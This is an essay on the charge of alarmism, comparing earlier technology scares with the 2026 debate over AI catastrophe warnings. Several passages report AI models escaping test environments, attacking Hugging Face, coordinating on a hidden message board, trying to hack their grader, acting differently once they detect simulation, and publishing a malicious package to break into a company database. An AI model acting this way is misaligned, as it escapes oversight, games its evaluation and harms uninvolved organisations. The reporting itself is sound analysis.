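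Raising the computer's threshold to 30 per cent did not significantly change how often students followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice improved both. Students with the advice alone made the recommended choice about 11 per cent more often than students with no advice, and those who also saw the probability made it 20 per cent more often. Their average expected cost fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, when the best possible was $920. Their trust in the forecasts also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though that could have been chance. The students were playing for a few dollars and saw the result at once, whereas people who hear a warning about a new technology may wait decades to find out whether it was right.

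### Fear, advocacy and admitting mistakes

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by stressing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering some 27,000 people and found that fear appeals usually work. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about 61 per cent of those who had not seen the message. Fear appeals worked better when they included advice on what people could do, and when the recommended behaviour was a single action rather than a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

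*Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, was less encouraging. It included only the six experiments that had varied both the threat and people's ability to do something about it, and had then measured their behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when people had an effective response available, and had no clear effect when they did not. This fits Y2K, where auditors' letters frightened company boards but also told them what to repair, whereas an ordinary reader of *Engines of Creation* could do very little about self-copying machines.

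Most of this research is about health, and nearly all of it measures whether a message persuaded people. A frightening message can persuade its audience and still damage the speaker's credibility a year later if the danger does not appear, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about this delayed effect.

In 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested directly whether advocacy makes a scientist less credible. They showed each participant one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, from reporting a finding to recommending a specific policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 Americans in the study trusted Wilson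 about as much when he urged action, or even backed a particular policy, as when he kept to the science. He lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power stations. Participants seem to have objected to that recommendation rather than to advocacy in general.

Later studies have produced conflicting results. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) bases its finding on an experiment with 1,000 Dutch people that used a text about making gardens greener, an uncontroversial subject. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large American experiment, cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy had to change. The cause a scientist supports and the audience probably matter more than whether the scientist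 takes a side. There is less evidence about protest, and *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) calls for more research on how it affects the credibility of science when scientists join climate demonstrations or break the law.

Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many experts fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, with a numerical range around it, and others read only that the figure was uncertain. The range barely reduced trust in the figure or its source. The vague statement reduced it somewhat more, but still not by much. Giving a number also helped in the road-salting experiment.

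There is less research on admitting mistakes. In 2016 Friederike Hendriks and colleagues had people read a science blogger's post, followed by a comment pointing out a flaw in it. Readers considered the blogger more honest and better-intentioned when he wrote the comment himself than when another scientist did. But the flaw was small, and he corrected it immediately. Nobody has shown that the public is equally forgiving when an expert withdraws a warning that has cost billions.

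### Does talk of AI catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that warning about AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. This version of the complaint that warnings themselves do damage is unusually easy to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

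Researchers showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI. Some saw headlines about catastrophe, others about present harms, and others about benefits, and all were then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout.

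This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited pages and time. A minister who holds a summit on extinction may well postpone a bill on discrimination even if voters want both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern soon after people read the headlines, and did not test how those people would regard the experts behind the warnings if no catastrophe came.

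### Warnings that are too mild

Experts who worry about looking alarmist can understate a danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues called this habit "erring on the side of least drama" in a paper that listed sea level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice among the effects climate scientists had underestimated. They blamed the values of science itself, which lead scientists to admire restraint, distrust emotion and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a less dramatic one.

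One of their examples is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but those figures left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica. The report mentioned this omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow, and its main range reached 82 centimetres, although it also used different emissions assumptions.

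Brysse and her colleagues make a stronger case that some projections were too low than that fear of criticism was the reason. Scientists could not agree on how to calculate the ice flow for the 2007 report, and leaving out a number that nobody can calculate is defensible even if nobody is calling you an alarmist. The bias was not universal either. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, against later measurements. After allowing for differences between the expected and actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, they found that 14 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements.

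Regulators can have more explicit reasons to keep quiet. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1987 analysis by David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden of why public health agencies tend not to respond to signs of harm. An agency that acknowledges a danger has to act on it, and may have to explain why it did not act earlier. The affected industry may also accuse it of creating hysteria.

The IPCC's 2007 report also made a famous mistake in the other direction, stating that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that it had no good evidence for the date, and opponents of climate policy have quoted the error ever since. Far fewer people have heard about the ice missing from the sea-level figures. An expert who compares the aftermath of these two errors has a selfish reason to prefer understating a danger, even when that gives people on low coasts less warning.

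## How has the charge been used against people who warn about AI, and how have they answered?

Some of the best-known people who warn about AI say publicly that it could kill everyone, though understating the danger would be the safer course. Critics have called them alarmists for years. The argument became much fiercer in September 2026, when a young researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

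### From GPT-2 to David Sacks

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it released a small version first and the full one in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the delay was a publicity stunt. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was at OpenAI then, and critics still hold GPT-2 against him. The columnist Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, cites it while complaining of "dramatic hand-wringing over relatively innocuous technology". GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly innocuous, but OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, and delaying a release to check for misuse does not amount to predicting a disaster.

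In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signers wanted governments to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics thought the danger was imaginary. Others, including the editors of Nature, complained that talk of doomsday distracted people from harm AI was already doing.

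In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering in reply to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of AI. About a week later, Amodei published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims about the company. He pointed out that many startups were Anthropic's customers, and that it had supported a Californian law that spares smaller developers. According to Lawfare, his long essay of January 2026 repeatedly asked legislators to be lenient with small companies that do not work at the frontier. Supporting such exemptions would be a poor way to crush startups through regulation, though the rules could still burden a middle-sized rival.

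### The resignation and the backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

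The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI.

Others had said such things for years, but Coxon spoke after an alarming summer. OpenAI had reported that experimental models had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time. The blogger thezvi wrote in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that many people had grown far more alarmed as they learned the details, such as the shared message board that OpenAI's models had used for months during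 training. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

On 12 September Amodei took up their phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He proposed that:

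- every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

In six posts on 14 September, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said fear of an AI takeover was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). Vice-President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, supported him (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

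The attack did not end Amodei's access to the White House, where he and the heads of other AI companies signed a one-page voluntary safety accord on 29 September. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks praises the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei calls the accord only "a start".

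### Is the danger exaggerated?

Trump gave no technical reason for thinking the danger isn't real. The psychologist Steven Pinker did, in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander that September. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. If he is right, a machine that thinks far faster than any biologist would still have to wait for the cells in an experiment to grow.

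Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition of intelligence, and that later models will become more intelligent until they surpass humans. He also argued that abilities tend to improve together, since the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

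This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to stop short of human ability, but it doesn't show that a more capable machine would turn against people, or that it could do without slow experiments. Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Readers can accept everything Alexander says about GPT-6 and still find that scenario hard to believe.

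Sharp lists practical obstacles to such stories. Biological weapons are hard to make, several people have to authorise a nuclear launch, and most large banks keep offline backups. He calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". Some of those fears are, but Amodei's September essay contains a fairly specific one. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

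That gives a deadline of September 2027. But Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he would not be proved wrong if it hadn't happened by then. Evaluators would have to test the ability directly, perhaps on a sealed network. Lawfare quotes him as writing in January that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". He could meet that standard by stating in advance which test result would reassure him.

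Sharp and Amodei agree about more of the Hugging Face attack than their tone suggests. Sharp writes that the damage was very limited, and Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the cost was minimal. Amodei fears a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned. Sharp doubts that AI agents will ever have malicious designs of their own, or that people would be helpless if they did. Tests on stronger models might settle this disagreement, but more argument about what happened in July will not.

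### Who gains from the fear?

A warning can be both profitable and true, so the question of who gains from talk of AI catastrophe needs separate evidence.

The accusers do not agree on the motive. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted regulation because the company would benefit. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He seems to have meant this as a sign of bad faith, but it makes Sacks's explanation harder to believe, because a company seeking an advantage would not ask for rules that would bankrupt it.

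Alexander responded at length to three versions of the theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In these versions, companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He considers all three "clearly false".

Alexander's best evidence is that people outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Seventy-two per cent wanted to give safety research a higher priority. The companies' marketing is very unlikely to have created a worry this common. The survey is weaker evidence that the worry is justified, because AI researchers are not necessarily experts on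 how civilisations end. Alexander overstates his case a little when he says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years, although he left in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

Alexander also shows that Amodei had these fears before his company existed, so he cannot have made them up to sell shares in it. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that competing laboratories would neglect safety.

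Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The evidence is mixed. AFP reported that the alarm in September sent stocks falling, and Amodei's essay made an enemy of the president. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or hype.

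People who leave AI companies are more convincing when they warn about AI. Coxon said his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Coxon could still have been mistaken or enjoyed the attention, but he was not protecting Anthropic's valuation.

These arguments are persuasive against the claim of a deliberate plot, but the political scientist Dave Karpf makes a different criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that he believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

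Karpf's best example is the outside evaluators. He notes that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who sit beside its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Enron's payments to its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the energy company's fraud. Karpf has some reason to expect promises to change, because Anthropic had already removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

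Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. By then evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. A speed limit would hold back both the leading company and everyone trying to catch up, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic would gain. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators would matter just as much under a law.

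The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with authority than with money. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists defer to these men when they say the inventions are dangerous. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Sharp reaches a similar conclusion with less sympathy, and wants people to treat AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Both men are arguing about who counts as an expert, which resembles Gieryn's boundary-work.

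Ball is right that an interviewer should have asked Hinton how he got the number. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, because his own examples of earlier warnings include ones from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

### Who pushed the backlash?

Tyler Johnston questioned the accusers' motives in turn. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, so he was not a neutral observer. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much AI safety research, a "doomer cult", and linking AI safety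 to the "woke left".

Each line of attack existed before September but spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups linked to the AI industry. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

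Johnston's analysis is decent evidence that people with money at stake helped to spread the accusation. It cannot show how much of the criticism they were responsible for, because he chose the accounts for their part in the backlash and searched for arguments he already associated with it. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, because Coxon's posts had 173 million views by then, and many people who disliked them would have replied at about the same time without prompting. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings, but he did not examine their posts in the same way. Having a stake in the debate does not make a warning false or a criticism of it unfair.

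### Does the warning itself do harm?

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that anyone who blindly believes the warnings will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that readers can worry about these risks and the dangers in the warnings at the same time. Amodei includes serious economic disruption among the dangers he lists, so someone who read him closely would not miss it.

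The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones makes a different complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), published on the website of Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against the AI industry. He thinks there is a serious risk that rogue AI will build biological weapons or attack power and water supplies, but he objects to "criti-hype", criticism of a technology that makes it sound more powerful than it is. After years of inflated claims and round numbers, he writes, people cannot tell whether a new catastrophe is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner" (a sale of shares). A person can therefore accuse those who warn about AI of exaggerating and still fear much the same disasters.

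Trump's version is about China. He argued that the United States must not lose the race to develop AI, and wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to impede AI. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's security, though he was worried about foreign powers using it, not about losing control of it. Amodei shares some of Trump's concern, and opposes an outright pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with those states as far as possible, but acknowledges that their compliance would be hard to verify.

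The public was uneasy about AI long before Coxon resigned. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests the importance Americans attach to AI rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the whole previous year. For Britain, Jones cites a figure of 89 per cent support for regulation from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. None of these polls measured whether people believe the warnings of extinction or trust those who give them. They do suggest that the public is still listening, unlike the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

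### What changed in the warnings

Amodei's warnings about the speed of AI development became stronger after 2025, even though he had been called an alarmist. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to prevent future dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a whole day to say hello. By September he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

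He says the change came because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents would do. The timing fits both reasons, and the employees' July statement shows that the idea was circulating before Coxon resigned. The charge of fearmongering doesn't explain the change, since it would have pushed him the other way.

Amodei could also describe actual incidents, in which agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program grading their work. The signers of the 2023 statement had no serious accident to point to. Critics who demanded evidence may have encouraged Amodei to lead with the incidents, but he would have had good reason to do so anyway.

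Nearer-term dangers were already prominent in January 2026. Amodei's essay that month covered attacks that might kill millions and governments that might use AI for repression. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the essay also listed AI companies as a danger, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. He may have been answering people who had complained since 2023 about distraction and self-interest, but cyberattacks and job losses had also become much easier to foresee as the models improved.

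Sharp recalls that Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and in October Jones mocked the industry's fondness for such round numbers. In November Amodei wrote that it was wrong to think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. Given the timing, it is plausible that mockery pushed him away from single figures. But he says he has thought this way since before he founded Anthropic, and a single figure does not show which precautions it assumes.

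In the November essay, Amodei is also polite about the White House and applauds its steps towards cooperation with China on safety. As a chief executive whom the president had insulted two months earlier, he had an obvious reason to be polite. But he was not retreating when he rejected a pause in the same essay, since he had already written in September that pacing did not mean halting.

The clearest effects of the charge are small. Amodei's statement of October 2025 was an explicit reply to accusations against Anthropic, and Coxon denied that he was taking part in a marketing stunt. Both men added a defence to their message without weakening the warning. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has kept talking about the risks "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", though few chief executives would admit that such accusations had made them more cautious about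 speaking out.

Amodei and Coxon are unusual because they chose to speak. A researcher who dropped a project or softened a paper to avoid being called a "doomer" would leave no essay to quote. A survey like Kempner's could estimate how many AI researchers have done this.

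## How far do the earlier cases resemble AI?

Critics and supporters of the AI warnings both cite earlier controversies as precedents, sometimes the same one. On 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the columnist Marie Boran opened *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) with "Grey goo! Frankenfoods! Killer bots!" She predicted that in 30 years somebody would be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. She claims that "the scarier the coinage, the less anyone checks the maths behind it", but grey goo is a bad example because Freitas checked Drexler's maths in great detail. Boran also thinks the loudest alarms have not come from the people building a technology before, but Berg and his co-signatories warned about their own field in 1974.

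Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, made a similar argument the same day, mostly with examples from war. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared a nuclear world war inevitable. Both predictions were wrong. But Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint is part of why there was no nuclear war, the people who warned about one may have helped prevent it.

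Writers on both sides of the AI debate cite Y2K. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) compares excitement about AI to "the hysteria over the Y2K bug". In *Do I Worry about AI?* (2026), Noll lists Y2K among things that were supposed to change everything, though his list also includes digital computers and the internet, which did. By contrast, Loeb's *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) calls Y2K "a challenge that was successfully met". Some people who fear AI accept the critics' view that Y2K was a false alarm. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* (late 2023), Noonan urged readers to treat AI as "Y2K, only real".

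CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, citing forecasts of famine and overpopulation. This series has the same bias as Hansen's list of supposed overreactions, because it leaves out the warnings everyone accepts as true.

When nanotechnology was new, the anthropologist Chris Toumey asked in *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005) how people choose which story from the past to apply to a new technology. He tried writing general lessons, which he called "platitudes", and found that they came in contradictory pairs. For example, only the rich can afford a new technology, but mass production soon makes it cheap. He then borrowed Bronislaw Malinowski's idea that the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific told stories about their ancestors largely to justify who held which land in the present. Toumey expected people to use the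 history of technology in much the same way.

He still thought comparisons could be useful if people admitted they were being selective and said which features had guided their choice. He chose recombinant DNA because it had attracted equally exaggerated hopes and fears. But he wrongly gives Berg's abandoned tumour-virus experiment as an example of the trouble public fears caused scientists. Berg had postponed it in 1971, before the public knew about it.

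### Five points of comparison

Following Toumey's advice, the table compares the cases on five features that affect whether a lesson from one of them applies to AI.

| | Can people test the danger safely first? | Deadline or known fix? | Do the warners build the technology? | Money at stake | Could people undo the worst harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Largely, with weakened bacteria and mice | No deadline; containment | Yes | Little at first | No |
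| GM crops | Partly, with feeding studies and field trials | No deadline; withdraw the crop | Mostly not | A large seed industry | Partly; genes can spread |
| Y2K | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Both | Many worked in software | Hundreds of billions of dollars in repairs | Mostly |
| Grey goo | No; nobody has built it | Neither | No, though Drexler promoted it | Billions of dollars in research funds | No |
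| AI | Partly; models may act differently in tests | Neither | Many do | $100 billion a year at two companies | Not if it caused extinction |

Testing worked well for recombinant DNA and Y2K partly because bacteria and payroll programs do not behave differently when they are being tested, whereas an AI model might. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had recreated one of its models' break-ins as a simulation and tested newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. A few years of experiments calmed most fears about the K-12 strain of E. coli, but similar experiments on AI would be less reassuring.

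Without a deadline, it is harder to judge the people who warn about AI. Everyone could see on 1 January 2000 that Yourdon had been wrong. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say afterwards that they were "90 percent right". The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to a sceptic who puts the chance at 1 per cent. The lack of a known fix matters more. Auditors could tell company boards what to repair before 2000, whereas Anthropic, by Evan Hubinger's account, has no plan yet for superintelligent AI.

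The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA could stop their own experiments, and their colleagues elsewhere stopped too. In her study of Asilomar, Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that agreement was easier because the field was small. She also reports that Berg, Watson and Singer noticed scientists who believed their own experiments were safe but worried about other people's. Robert Pollack, who first challenged Berg, said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. People who build AI know a lot about what might go wrong with it, so their warnings deserve attention. But this history is a reason to be more sceptical when they say their own company can be trusted to continue.

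Far more money is at stake in AI than in recombinant DNA in 1975. Rees thought commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today. But Grace found that companies, which had more money to spend on safety, followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more strictly than most universities did. The money in AI may therefore make it harder to arrange a halt, but no harder to take ordinary precautions.

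A partial precaution is worth less when people can't undo the harm. Grace imagines germs that escape from a laboratory once a month, and safety rules that halve the escapes. If the germs cause stomach aches, the rules prevent half the stomach aches. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules delay that by about a month. Most of the damage AI has done so far is more like the stomach aches, so companies can learn from it. Quiggin's policy of "fix on failure" suits that kind of harm but would be useless against extinction.

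### Lessons from Asilomar and nanotechnology

Grace wrote her study in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. She started with six features that had made work on AI safety look unpromising to an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell:

- the problem was new;
- few eminent scientists were worried;
- the prediction was complicated;
- the precautions would be useless if the danger was unreal;
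- researchers would get little feedback on whether they were succeeding;
- they were acting 15 years or more ahead.

She found that Asilomar had shared most of these disadvantages, with two main exceptions. Many eminent biologists were worried, and their worries were about experiments they could already do. David Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

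AI has changed on both points since 2015. Leading AI researchers signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Amodei now describes dangers he thinks could arrive within a year. Apart from the money, Asilomar is therefore a closer precedent than it was when Grace wrote. But Asilomar shows only that scientists can organise a pause. The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have been enough against a real one. Grace notes that the crippled bacteria were less crippled than their designers believed.

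Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that self-policing was only a small part of the Asilomar episode, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves. The Cambridge review board added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to the federal rules, and citizens in several other towns worked out rules of their own. The essay also describes a pause in publishing that backfired. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act. An AI company that stopped publishing its research might alarm its rivals in the same way.

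In 2023 Andrew Maynard, who had studied the risks of nanotechnology for years, and a co-author argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology had thrived because its leaders consulted widely and early. They complained that the White House was mostly consulting the heads of AI companies, and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Their advice to consult more widely is sensible, since someone who cannot build an AI model may still understand how it would affect a hospital or a school. But they give only weak evidence that consultation was why nanotechnology thrived. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology in the years when it might have frightened them, and a public that is not paying attention will stay calm whether or not anyone consults it, whereas people are paying attention to AI.

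Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K. He says it shows how a dull technical choice can become dangerous once everything depends on it, but not whether AI will end the world. American data standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer warned people in print to use them with "extreme caution", and hardly anyone acted on his warning for more than twenty years. Loeb wants people to look for similar choices now, while banks and telephone companies are building AI into their systems. This advice is useful even to someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd.

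### Were the forecasts too high?

Comparisons with earlier scares often assume that people are exaggerating what AI can do, which can be checked against past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published its model's solution to one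 of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Some forecasters came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The forecasts were far off only on a test of hacking, where AI did much better than expected. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

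These results badly weaken the claim that the people running AI companies invented the speed of progress to impress investors. They say much less about extinction, because a fast-improving machine may still be harmless or easy to control. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody puts the chance that AI surpasses humans within ten years at 50 per cent, the chance that it would then turn against people at 20 per cent, and the chance that nobody could stop it at 10 per cent. The chance of disaster is

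0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

If she raises the first number to 90 per cent because of Todd's findings, the answer rises to 1.8 per cent. Even complete certainty about the speed of progress would only double her original estimate. Most of the disagreement comes from the other two numbers, and Todd's scores contain almost no information about them.

### What the break-ins showed

The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about the second number. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computers. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model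 used a login leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

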